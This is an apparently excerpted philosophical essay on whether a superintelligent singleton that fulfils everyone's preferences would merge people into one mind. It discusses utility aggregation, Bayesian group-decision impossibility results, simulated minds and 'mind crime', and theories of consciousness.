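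Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why individual preferences don't provide a common scale for comparing people's well-being. A theory that measures well-being by preferences starts with a separate ranking for each person, and no position in one ranking refers to a position in another. Yet some comparisons between people are obviously true. If Donald gives $5 to pay for a mosquito net, he loses less than the child who receives it can expect to gain. Even a singleton with a perfect model of every person would need another source for a common scale.

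Harsanyi's solution was to use extended preferences, which are preferences for being one person in one situation over being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman imagine Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. An observer might prefer eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. Such preferences put both diners on one scale. Harsanyi then supposed that an impartial observer has an equal chance of turning out to be each member of society. If the observer treats this as an ordinary gamble, it will rank societies by the average of everyone's utility.

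Mongin shows that the argument also needs every observer to have the same extended preferences. Without that assumption, each observer i arrives at a separate average,

Wᵢ = (uᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂ + … + uᵢₙ) / n,

where uᵢ₁ is the first person's utility as observer i measures it. Two observers could agree on all the facts, be equally impartial and still disagree about the wall.

Harsanyi thought such disagreements would vanish as psychology advanced. He argued that people's tastes have causes that science can discover, so observers who knew all the causes would make the same comparisons. Mongin replies that knowing the causes would give observers the same predictions of how satisfied people would be, but not the same preferences. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker lives near a poor, light-hearted shoemaker. The banker might prefer the shoemaker's life, tastes included, while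 the shoemaker preferred the banker's, even if both understood both lives completely and could predict perfectly how satisfied each man would be.

A superintelligence might avoid the problem if satisfaction were an objective quantity that it could measure in each person. Mongin accepts that observers could agree about such a quantity. But they would then rely on a theory of what makes a life go well, and the extended preferences would no longer be needed.

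Greaves and Lederman make a similar point with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement above money, so she would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a banker with a banker's tastes. Neil has the opposite values and the opposite preference. Telling them what caused each set of tastes doesn't resolve their disagreement, since their own histories have also shaped how they respond to the information. Olga might even prefer that she live as an academic if she had a banker's tastes, leaving those tastes unsatisfied. If the singleton compared people's lives as Olga does, its own values would affect how much everyone else's preferences counted.

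Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of building a common scale from extended preferences has an unacceptable result. If observers can disagree as freely as Olga and Neil, the scale may conflict with what people want for their own lives. If observers must respect what each person wants for their own life but can disagree about everything else, most comparisons between people will have no answer, because one dissenter can block a comparison. If fully informed and rational observers must agree about everything, nobody's ideal preferences can be worked out separately, and what Robert would ideally want may depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her.

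This last option comes closer to premise 4 than the weighted sum does. Robert's extrapolated preferences would no longer be his alone, because the theory would settle everyone's at once. Greaves and Lederman find this result unattractive and suggest looking elsewhere for a scale. One possibility is to score each outcome by its place in each person's ranking. With only the three options for the wall, every option scores 4 in total, so they tie, but a ranking of everything that could happen to Ana and her neighbour would contain more information. Another possibility is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as we seem to do when we say that one child wants ice cream more than another does. A machine could discover the right weights if there are such facts, but otherwise its designers have to choose them.

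### Deciding for many people without becoming them

The American philosopher Roderick Firth described an observer who surveys people's preferences from the outside, without taking them on. Williams quotes him as calling this observer "omniscient, disinterested, dispassionate, but otherwise normal". Williams objects that such an observer has no reason to choose anything. Unless it cares about the preferences it knows about, it might as well frustrate as many of them as possible.

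A machine with the goal "satisfy whatever people want" has the motive that Firth's observer lacks, and it can keep track of whose wish each one is. A singleton with this goal would be Firth's observer with one desire added. It could do everything the absorption argument requires of a preference-fulfilling machine without becoming a World Agent.

Adam Smith's impartial spectator, from *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), is instead a well-informed bystander with no special connection to either side, who asks whether each person's feelings are justified. In Smith's example, a man in a race may run as hard as he can, but if he trips a rival, the spectators share the rival's resentment. In the flood wall case, Smith's spectator would ask whether the neighbour was right to resent the water on his fields, rather than add up scores. The answer might depend on who had settled on the river first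 and whether Ana had offered to pay for the damage. The weighted sum leaves these facts out unless somebody has preferences about them. Rawls's charge is against spectators who merge people's desires, so it doesn't apply to Smith's. But Smith's spectator needs standards for deciding when resentment is justified, so a machine that copied him would be doing more than fulfilling preferences.

Parfit challenged the other half of Rawls's comparison, the unity of a single life. On his view, called reductionism, a person's existence over time consists in a body, a brain and a series of connected mental states, such as memories and intentions, with no further fact that makes them all one person's. These connections can be stronger or weaker, and Ana at seventy may remember little of what she cared about at twenty. If so, a trade-off between those two stages of her life is somewhat like a trade-off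 between two people. Parfit therefore suggested that utilitarians might ignore the boundaries between lives because they think a person is a little like a group, rather than because they mistake a group for a person.

Reductionism may weaken the complaint about trade-offs or strengthen it. Someone who objects to burdening one person for another's benefit might also begin to object to burdening a child for the benefit of the adult she will become. In either case, reductionism gives premise 4 little support. Parfit's argument implies that each person is less unified than we thought, but it does not connect Ana's memories to her neighbour's. A machine does not connect them by adding both people's preferences together, either.

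Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that even a strict utilitarian can care about people separately. He imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. Saving either would produce the same total benefit, so she is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with critics of utilitarianism that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because she wants only the greatest total well-being and treats each victim as a replaceable means to it.

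But a utilitarian could instead have a separate, equally strong desire for each person's well-being. Faced with the same two victims, she would be torn, and she would regret the death of the one she didn't save for that person's sake. Chappell and Meissner compare her to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. The art lover thinks the sacrifice was worth it but still misses the painting. In a later post, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell calls it "obscene" to view human lives as interchangeable in the way banknotes are.

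For the singleton, this is the difference between a machine that wants W to be high and one that wants u₁ to be high, u₂ to be high, and so on for everyone. Seth Lazar questions whether there is any difference. In a passage quoted in *Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018), he argues that aggregate well-being just is the well-being of all the individuals taken together, so anyone who values the whole already values its parts. The two machines would rank every option the same way, so nobody could tell them apart from their choices alone. Chappell's view implies that they still differ in what motivates them, but if Lazar is right, even the machine that wants only a high total values Ana and her neighbour as individuals. Neither view supports the claim that adding up their preferences turns them into one person.

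*Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (Moran 2025) distinguishes whose desire something is from what it is a desire for. People who believe that everyone is selfish often confuse the two. They notice that all of a man's desires are his own and conclude that they must all be for his own benefit, even when he is helping a stranger across the street. Premise 4 can lead to a similar mistake. All the desires that produce the singleton's decision may belong to the singleton, but one of them can be a desire that Ana get what she wants and another a desire that her neighbour get what he wants.

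Moran also takes up Rawls's remark about perfect altruists, people who want only that others get what they want. Such a person can succeed only if somebody else wants something in particular. If everyone at a meeting votes to do whatever the others want, there is nothing to decide. Moran applies the same reasoning to an ideal observer who wants people's lives to go well. The observer's concern has no content until the people themselves care about other things, such as boats, fields and daughters. Likewise, a singleton whose only aim is to fulfil preferences could not be the only one with desires, because its own desire would then have no object.

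## Combining beliefs as well as preferences

Harsanyi's weighted sum assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. People often disagree about that, and premise 4 is about a system that has taken in their beliefs as well as their wishes. Economists have asked whether a group with different beliefs and values can act like one rational individual. The answer depends on how many of the group's unanimous preferences that individual has to respect.

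### An agreement that rests on disagreement

Economists usually model a rational individual with subjective expected utility, which represents beliefs as probabilities and values as numbers called utilities. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The decision depends on how likely the walker thinks rain is, and on how much the walker values staying dry and having nothing to carry. The expected utility of an option a is

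EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a(s)),

where s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is the probability the person gives it, and U(a(s)) is the utility of the option's outcome in that state. A rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives.

Suppose Ana's town is thinking of dredging the river. If the riverbed is gravel, the channel will stay deep, so larger boats will come to Ana's yard, but Ben, who traps eels, will lose the shallows where he works. If the bed is mud, the project will fail, and silt will block Ana's slipway while the eels thrive. Ana is 90% sure of gravel and Ben is 90% sure of mud. Leaving the river alone is worth 0 to both.

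| | Dredging works | Dredging fails | Believed chance that it works | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −5 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 |
| Ben | −5 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | | |

Both want the town to dredge, yet the total is −4 whatever the bed is made of. They agree only because each expects the other to lose. Ana gains on average only if the chance of success is above 5/6, and Ben only if it is below 1/6, so no single probability would make the project attractive to both.

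Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. In his main example, everybody in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The rest treasure it and believe their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. Mongin argues that a funder should not treat this agreement as a reason to build. People's reasons conflict, so on their own they give no reason to refuse the bridge either. Agreement on a voting rule can be spurious in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each camp believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

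Mongin shows that, in the standard version of the model, whenever two people have different probabilities and opposite preferences about one pair of outcomes, there are infinitely many bets on which they agree for opposite reasons. A singleton that could arrange almost anything would have a great many of these bets available.

Mongin also thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want only the destruction, sentimentalists want only the comfort, and each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. This example gives a weaker reason not to act on the agreement, at least for a system that aims to give people what they want. Both groups would get an outcome they prefer on balance, whereas either Ana or Ben is certain to be badly disappointed.

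### Why the beliefs and values do not fit together

The Pareto principle requires a decision-maker to prefer one option to another whenever everyone else does. A stronger version adds that the decision-maker must be indifferent when everyone else is, and must prefer an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Both versions seem mild, and a machine that existed to fulfil preferences would need a good reason to reject either.

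Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, looked for a procedure that would turn any group into a single expected-utility maximiser. The group's beliefs had to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If all the members shared a belief, the group had to share it, and the group's choices had to satisfy the Pareto principle. They proved that under these conditions the group must always take its beliefs from the same member.

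*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) later reached a similar result for a fixed set of people, without assuming that the group pools beliefs and values separately. The results are simplest for two people who differ in both beliefs and values, a case that Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* covers in detail. In this case, a decision-maker that maximises expected utility and satisfies the basic principle must have exactly the beliefs and values of one of the two. Under the stronger principle, no such decision-maker can exist, because copying Ana would mean ignoring Ben's preference when Ana is indifferent and he is not.

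The river shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respecting unanimity forces the system to score options by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Suppose that Ana and Ben have equal weights, and that the system could produce any outcome whatever the bed is made of. Multiplying each person's utility by that person's probability and adding the results gives these scores:

| | Deep channel | Silted river | River as it is |
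|---|---|---|---|
| Bed is gravel | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 | −0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4 | 0 |
| Bed is mud | 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.4 | −0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = +0.4 | 0 |

For a single person, each row would be that person's probability for the state multiplied by the same utilities, so the rows would be proportional. Here the outcomes rank in opposite orders in the two rows. Anyone with these scores would want a deep channel if the bed were gravel and a silted river if it were mud, although neither Ana nor Ben cares what the bed is made of. Other weights change the numbers, but the rows are proportional only if one person's weight is zero.

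The theorem has exceptions. If everyone has the same beliefs, Harsanyi's sum works, and if everyone has the same values, the system can average their beliefs. For larger groups, the proof also requires people to differ enough from one another. For example, to show that the system must take its beliefs from one person, Mongin assumes that nobody's utilities can be obtained by combining other people's. When they can, less dictatorial solutions may exist.

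Another exception arises if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. This is sometimes reasonable, since money is worth something different to a person who has died. If the model allows any such dependence, the table above describes an acceptable agent and the impossibility disappears. But Mongin points out that the agent no longer has definite beliefs. Each score is a probability multiplied by a utility, and nothing determines how to separate them. A score of 0.4 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 0.8, or 0.1 times 4. The system could respect every unanimous preference, but there would be no fact about how likely it thought gravel was.

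More flexible theories of decision do not always avoid the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility result for a much more general class of preferences.

### Respecting fewer agreements

If spurious agreements don't count, the Pareto principle is too strong. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) illustrate this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. The gentlemen's utilities are the same as Ana's and Ben's. Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle to options for which everyone assigns the same probability to each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

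They prove that a society of expected-utility maximisers satisfies this condition exactly when its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. With equal weights, the merged agent gives dredging a 50% chance of working, expects a total of −4 from it and leaves the river alone. This single agent draws on everyone's beliefs and values, which is much of what premise 4 describes, but it refuses to dredge when Ana and Ben both ask for dredging.

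Averaging beliefs also causes problems when new evidence arrives. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) adds a third possibility to the duel, that the second gentleman has a better weapon.

| Probability that | First gentleman | Second gentleman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is stronger | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The second is stronger | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The second has a better weapon | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

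Both men then learn that there is no better weapon. The chance that the first man is stronger becomes 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, if the group updates its own average, but only 0.72 if each man updates separately and the group averages the results. In Dietrich's version, this changes the group's decision, because the duel has a positive expected utility at 0.83 and a negative one at 0.72. A singleton that averaged people's beliefs would therefore make plans for a particular piece of news and then abandon them when that news arrived.

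The remedy is to multiply people's probabilities instead of adding them. For two people with equal weights, the group takes the square root of the product for each state and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Both calculations then give about 0.80. Dietrich proves that a group that meets a minimal version of the Pareto principle and a technical condition can both maximise expected utility and update correctly only if it combines beliefs by a rule of this general form and utilities by a weighted sum. This version of the Pareto principle applies only when everybody has the same beliefs about everything, so it rarely applies even to two people and never to billions.

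Multiplying beliefs also handles private information better than averaging them. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose that 10% are white and that Ana and Ben each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Both draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other drew white, so averaging their beliefs gives a 10% chance of two white balls. But Ana has ruled out every case in which she drew black, and Ben has ruled out every case in which he did, so multiplying their probabilities leaves two white balls as the only possibility. An observer who understood the set-up could work this out from their answers, and so could Ana and Ben if they shared them.

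In such cases, according to *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), even the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues can commit society to a choice that everyone would reject if they pooled their private information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would already know enough to do the pooling. This is especially true of a singleton, because its models of Ana and Ben would include what each had seen. It could use that evidence directly, so it would have little reason to average their conclusions.

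Other proposals filter unanimous preferences differently. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that "tastes cannot be wrong" but beliefs can. A unanimous preference therefore counts only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone, a test that the dredging fails. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* limits the principle to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), society holds a set of probability estimates instead of a single one, and one of the paper's conditions requires the set to include every combination of individual beliefs. This accommodates everyone's beliefs, but a system that regards any chance between 10% and 90% as possible has no definite estimate for the riverbed.

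### Keeping each person's beliefs with their values

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, approaches the problem from the other side. Suppose that two people with different beliefs are about to build a machine that will act for both of them. They want a policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each of them judges policies by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy meets this standard only if, at every step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

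w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂]

for some fixed starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that the first person's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first person would now expect from the action. The machine therefore uses Ana's beliefs to work out what is good for Ana and Ben's to work out what is good for Ben. It also gives more weight to whoever has predicted events better.

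For example, suppose Ana and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each. Ana gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.3, and it rains. Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it had stayed dry, the new weights would have been 0.125 for Ana and 0.875 for Ben.

The calculation is the same as in Bayes' rule, but the result is how much each person's wishes count. The effect is like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that they will show a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27,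 compared with 20 from splitting it. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, because it ignores the colour except when two divisions are tied. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. Harsanyi's fixed weights are correct only when Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, since the observations then multiply both weights by the same number.

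*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem for any number of people and points out that efficient contracts tend to contain hidden bets of this kind. It adds that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract after the bets are settled. For a singleton's subjects, the stakes could be very high. If Ana and Ben repeat their forecasts for ten days and it rains every day, her weight becomes 59,049 times his. The machine will then do almost nothing for him unless the loss to her is tiny. Ben would have accepted the policy on the first day because he expected dry weather, but that makes the agreement as spurious as the one to dredge. Critch's rule does approve the dredging when the weights are equal.

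The theorem has other limits. Giving Ana everything and ignoring Ben is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. It assumes that both people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is a strong assumption, because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities, and whose current probabilities are common knowledge between them, must agree. People might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. A later paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), similarly finds that what the combined system should value depends on its history as well as its current situation when people differ in how they value the present against the future.

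One part of Critch's proof seems to help premise 4. He shows that the machine behaves exactly like one agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Ana's beliefs are correct and it is right to fulfil her wishes, and in the other, the same is true of Ben. The changing weights are then an ordinary agent's changing confidence about which world it is in. Critch suggests that a person who reasoned like this might feel that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

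He also calls the choice between the two worlds a fiction. Rain may be evidence that Ana is the better forecaster, but not that her wishes matter more. The imaginary agent escapes Mongin's theorem only because its values depend on which world it is in. It also has to keep two complete outlooks, each pairing one person's beliefs with that person's values. If it used Ana's probabilities to pursue Ben's wishes, it would lose the efficiency that the theorem describes.

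### What a singleton could do about the river

A singleton could survey the riverbed. If it found mud, it would know that Ana would lose 5 from dredging and Ben would gain 1, and it would not need either of their guesses. Mongin describes a school of economists who recommend that the decision-maker combine people's values but use its own probabilities. He objects that they do not say where those probabilities should come from. A superintelligence with good instruments could often get them from its own measurements, and it could still treat people's beliefs as evidence, as with the urn.

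The system treated Ana the same way at the footbridge, when it used her mistaken belief only to predict where she would go. At the river, it overrules both her and Ben, although they have asked for the same thing. It could avoid that by publishing the survey, since Ana would then probably withdraw her support and the request would no longer be unanimous. If people had seen all the evidence and still disagreed, the system could either continue using its own probabilities or keep each person's beliefs labelled and follow Critch's rule.

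The superintelligence cannot, in general, merge everyone's beliefs and values into one coherent agent that also respects every unanimous preference. A builder who cared more about having a single mind than about unanimity could still use Dietrich's method. In the river example, Ana is nearly certain that the bed is gravel and Ben is nearly certain that it isn't. Multiplying their probabilities produces the same figure for gravel as for mud, so the merged mind would give dredging a 50% chance of working, which neither of them believes.

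## Whether a detailed model is itself a person

The merged mind that gave dredging a 50% chance of working was only a set of probabilities and utilities, simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. To include a person's mind, the machine would have to contain something that feels, such as a simulated Ana who grieves for her yard. If the simulation remembered Ana's childhood and believed it was Ana, the machine could seem to have literally absorbed her.

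### Mind crime

Bostrom calls the moral side of this problem "mind crime", meaning the mistreatment of computational processes that matter morally. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* summarises his classification, in which mind crime is one of three ways a superintelligence project could end in catastrophe. The other two happen in the outside world, where a machine might satisfy its goals in a way nobody intended or convert everything within reach into equipment, but mind crime could happen entirely inside the machine without anyone outside noticing.

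Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* compares predicting people with predicting planets. Early astronomers fitted cycles upon cycles to the lights in the sky. Later ones calculated each planet's position from moment to moment using a simplified version of the planet itself, which was accurate enough to reveal Neptune from irregularities in the path of Uranus. Even a machine with no cruel intent might make the same move if it looked for the most accurate model of human beings, going from summarising what people do to running simplified people. If asked whether it was conscious, such a model of Yudkowsky would say yes for much the same reason that he does.

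There could be far more of these models than people, since, as the LessWrong article on the subject points out, nothing limits a machine to one model per person. A singleton that tested 20 ways of breaking a piece of news to each of eight billion people would run 160 billion models, stopping each one when it had the answer. Yudkowsky worries about hypotheses that are people, "who die when they are disproven." Even ordinary tasks can require a model of somebody's mind, since a machine that reads a toaster oven's instructions has to work out what their writer meant.

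Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists two other routes, through models of alien civilisations and through parts of the machine's own software that happen to be conscious. Neither involves Ana or anyone else the singleton governs, so they add nothing to the case for absorption.

### A test that must never clear a person

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that the machine applies to a computation before running it. The test returns 0 only if the computation is definitely not a person. It returns 1 for every person and may do so for some things that are not people, so 1 means "don't know".

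Suppose that a machine has 1,000 candidate models of human behaviour and that ten of them would be people. A test succeeds if it clears 600 harmless models and holds back the other 390 along with the ten, though the machine's predictions may be worse as a result. It fails if it clears 985 harmless models and one that would be a person, because the machine might run that model billions of times. Several tests can be combined by letting a model run if any one of them clears it. A second test then can't catch the first one's mistakes, so each test has to be safe by itself.

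A test that returned 1 for everything would never clear a person, but it would be useless because it would clear nothing else either. The hard part is clearing programs complex enough to predict people acceptably. In 2008, Yudkowsky had only trivial tests. He thought that finding a useful one would in theory require solving only half the problem of consciousness, since it is enough to know when a process is *not* conscious. He suspected that in practice nobody could solve that half without solving the rest.

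The builders can't simply ask the machine for a test of personhood. According to LessWrong, predicting what people would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought might require the machine to simulate people thinking for that long. The machine would therefore need the test before it could safely look for one. This problem is especially acute for coherent extrapolated volition.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the test could forbid only some ways of considering a hypothesis about Ana, such as running it in detail, and still let the machine reason about the hypothesis's abstract properties. Whether that would be safe depends on how reasoning about a person differs from running one.

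### Three ways to predict Ana

The singleton could predict Ana's reaction statistically, for example by looking up what happened to 10,000 other people who lost small businesses and adjusting for her age, savings and family. It could also reason, as a friend would, that she is proud and would hide her distress from her daughter, so she would probably say that she had been meaning to retire. Or it could run a process whose states lead to one another as Ana's thoughts and feelings do, give that process the news, and observe how it responds.

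Theories of consciousness differ on which of these would produce a conscious subject. Functionalists would look for a system organised like a mind. In global workspace theory, a state is conscious when a mind broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. In higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), applies to the hardware, not the program. On biological views, consciousness needs living tissue or something with the same causal powers.

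| Theory | Statistics | Reasoning about Ana | Running her causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | No subject | No second Ana, though the reasoner may be a subject | A subject, if the detail is fine enough |
| Global workspace | No subject | No second Ana, unless the reasoning builds a workspace for her | A subject, if her workspace is in the model |
| Higher-order | No subject | No: "Ana grieves" represents the grief as hers | A subject, if the model represents its own grief |
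| Integrated information | Depends on the chips | Depends on the chips | Almost certainly none on ordinary chips |
| Biological | No subject | No subject | No subject |

Under the views in the last two rows, a perfect simulation of Ana would not be conscious, just as a weather forecast is not wet. The forum post *Dreams of AIXI* argues that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will create whole inhabited universes as a by-product of prediction. A reply rejects this because "simulation does not create things," though it acknowledges that this is a minority view on that forum. The reply also makes an objection that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, which is that the post relies on a search through all possible programs, and this would need far more memory and time than the observable universe could provide.

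The boundary between the second and third columns is also less clear than it looks in the table. Instead of running one exact Ana, an efficient machine might carry a range of possible Anas through the calculation together, 60% of them proud and 40% relieved, and update the percentages at each step. Yudkowsky argues that such a model may still be sentient despite being abstract, since an element marked "abstract" is still a working part of the computation. A further argument from LessWrong is that a model of a range of possible people could contain enough of a mind to be somebody, without being any particular one of them.

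For a functionalist, then, the risk is real but depends on the method. A singleton that needs to know only whether Ana will accept a grant can rely on statistics. It is pushed towards the third column by questions it can't answer with statistics, such as how she in particular would change over decades of reflection.

### A second Ana

Suppose the singleton does run a conscious model of Ana, which remembers her first boat and her daughter's birth and is sure that it is Ana. Has the singleton absorbed her?

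Ana is still in her boatyard, caulking a hull. When she hits her thumb, the model feels nothing, and when the model hears that the yard has closed, Ana isn't upset. Each can suffer while the other is content, so there are now two subjects where there used to be one. The model's sincere belief that it is Ana doesn't make them one subject, because such a belief can be false.

Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two minds in exactly the same state are still two minds, because running a painful experience in two brains makes two painful experiences. But the singleton's model of Ana would rarely be in exactly the same state as Ana. The singleton runs the model to learn what she will do next, or would do if things were different, so the model has to get ahead of her or be given news she has not heard, and from then on their experiences differ.

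Modelling Ana would not move her into the machine under either of two theories of personal identity. The model was never Ana if a person is a living body. If a person is instead a chain of memories and intentions, as in Parfit's account, both the woman in the yard and the model continue the Ana of last week, and she has branched. Something like a move into the machine would take a further act, such as killing her and letting the model carry on. On Parfit's account, she might then survive inside the machine, but the singleton would not need to do this to know what she wants.

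Inclusion would therefore have the opposite effect to the one in premise 4, where billions of minds become one. A singleton that modelled people in the third way would leave the existing billions of minds as they were and add billions more.

### Minds inside other minds

The new subjects would still be inside the singleton. The model of Ana runs on the singleton's hardware, and its states are among the singleton's states. If the singleton is conscious, the model's grief might also be the singleton's, and the copies would be parts of one mind, whether or not the people they model were.

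Hilary Putnam, who did much to establish functionalism, ruled this out in 1967 by stipulating that nothing that feels pain has parts that could feel pain on their own. He wanted to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could feel pain as a single creature. Ned Block replied with a story about a region of space where tiny intelligent beings build spaceships that behave exactly like elementary particles. A human settler there eats the local food, and over the years these ships replace the matter in the settler's brain. It would be odd if the settler stopped being conscious just because the new particles contained intelligent beings.

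Eric Schwitzgebel pressed the point further in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). He imagines aliens shaped like woolly mammoths whose heads contain colonies of insects instead of neurons. They talk, trade and write poetry, and he thinks a materialist has no good reason to deny that they are conscious, whatever the insects feel. If a conscious whole can have conscious parts, a conscious singleton could contain a conscious model of Ana. The two need not be one subject, since an insect may be frightened while the mammoth it is part of enjoys a poem.

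Luke Roelofs, in *Combining Minds* (2019), defends a closer relation, in which a whole can share the experiences of its parts. The model's grief would then be a single experience belonging to both the model and the larger mind, as one wall can belong to two houses. The model would still be a subject. In the larger mind, its grief would occur among many other experiences, and how unified these were would depend on the connections between them. If the singleton kept its models apart so that they didn't influence each other's predictions, it might share in Ana's grief and her neighbour's relief without anything in it experiencing the two together.

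Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, when conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest Φ exists as a subject. Suppose a machine has special chips that physically reproduce Ana's causal structure, and that these chips have a Φ of 40 while the machine as a whole has 25. Then only the chips are conscious, as a second Ana. If engineers strengthen the connections until the whole machine reaches 50, it becomes the only subject and the second Ana stops being one, although her circuits may be doing almost exactly what they did before.

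This is real absorption, in which one mind merges into another, and the theory implies that it could happen to brains as well. If a cable joined Ana's brain to her neighbour's and carried more and more traffic, at some point the pair would have a higher Φ than either brain alone, and one mind would replace two. A singleton that watches Ana through cameras and stores what it learns has no such connection with her, so on this theory her mind stays separate however accurate the model becomes. Schwitzgebel finds the exclusion rule hard to believe, partly because it implies that a small change in the organisation of a large group could extinguish the consciousness of everyone in it. In work with Sophie Nelson, he has also suggested that the number of subjects in a system need not be a definite whole number. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether the singleton and its model are one mind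 or two.

### Omnisubjectivity

Philosophers of religion have argued in detail about whether one mind can know all others from the inside. Linda Zagzebski, in *Omnisubjectivity* (2008), holds that an all-knowing God must grasp every conscious being's first-person perspective perfectly and completely, and can do so without being identical to any of those beings.

Linda Zagzebski imagines seeing in a mirror that a woman is trailing sugar across the supermarket, and then realising that she is the woman. Only the second thought makes her blush and start cleaning up. A God who knew only that Zagzebski had spilled some sugar would miss the difference between her two states of mind. To grasp it, he has to take up her viewpoint without concluding that he spilled the sugar himself. A singleton is in a similar position when Ana thinks "I'm late". It has to predict that she will hurry, and it would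 predict poorly if it concluded that it was late too.

Zagzebski's model for this is empathy. Suppose a woman's friend never got on with her mother, who has just died, and feels grief mixed with anger and guilt. The woman, who loves her own mother, imagines the loss as her friend experiences it. She has two perspectives at once, because she takes on her friend's feeling out of her own affection and knows throughout that she is not the bereaved one. Zagzebski adds that an empathetic emotion is consciously a representation and no longer has a purpose once the original disappears. Even perfect empathy would therefore not count as adoption under the boatyard test, because the wish it reproduces remains labelled as Ana's and lapses when hers does.

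She also makes a claim very like premise 1, that ideal governance of the world seems to require grasping the conscious states that creatures *would* have, since God could not otherwise know what to create (quoted in Mullins, 2025, *Omnisubjectivity, Divine Imagination, and the Particular Problem of Creation*). Mullins objects that before creation there is nobody to empathise with. A machine comparing two futures for Ana has the same problem, as neither future has happened. It could run both, but if the runs were conscious, somebody would have to live through the worse future for the machine to find out that it was worse.

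Several critics doubt that empathy could deliver what Zagzebski wants from it, and she raised one difficulty herself. A man in complete despair is aware of nothing else, but an empathiser is always aware of being somebody else, so God would never know despair quite as the man does. Mullins does not see this as a problem. He writes that if God came to know "I am the great philosopher Linda Zagzebski", God "would have lost His mind". On his view, losing all awareness of being somebody else would make an empathiser confused rather than better at empathising.

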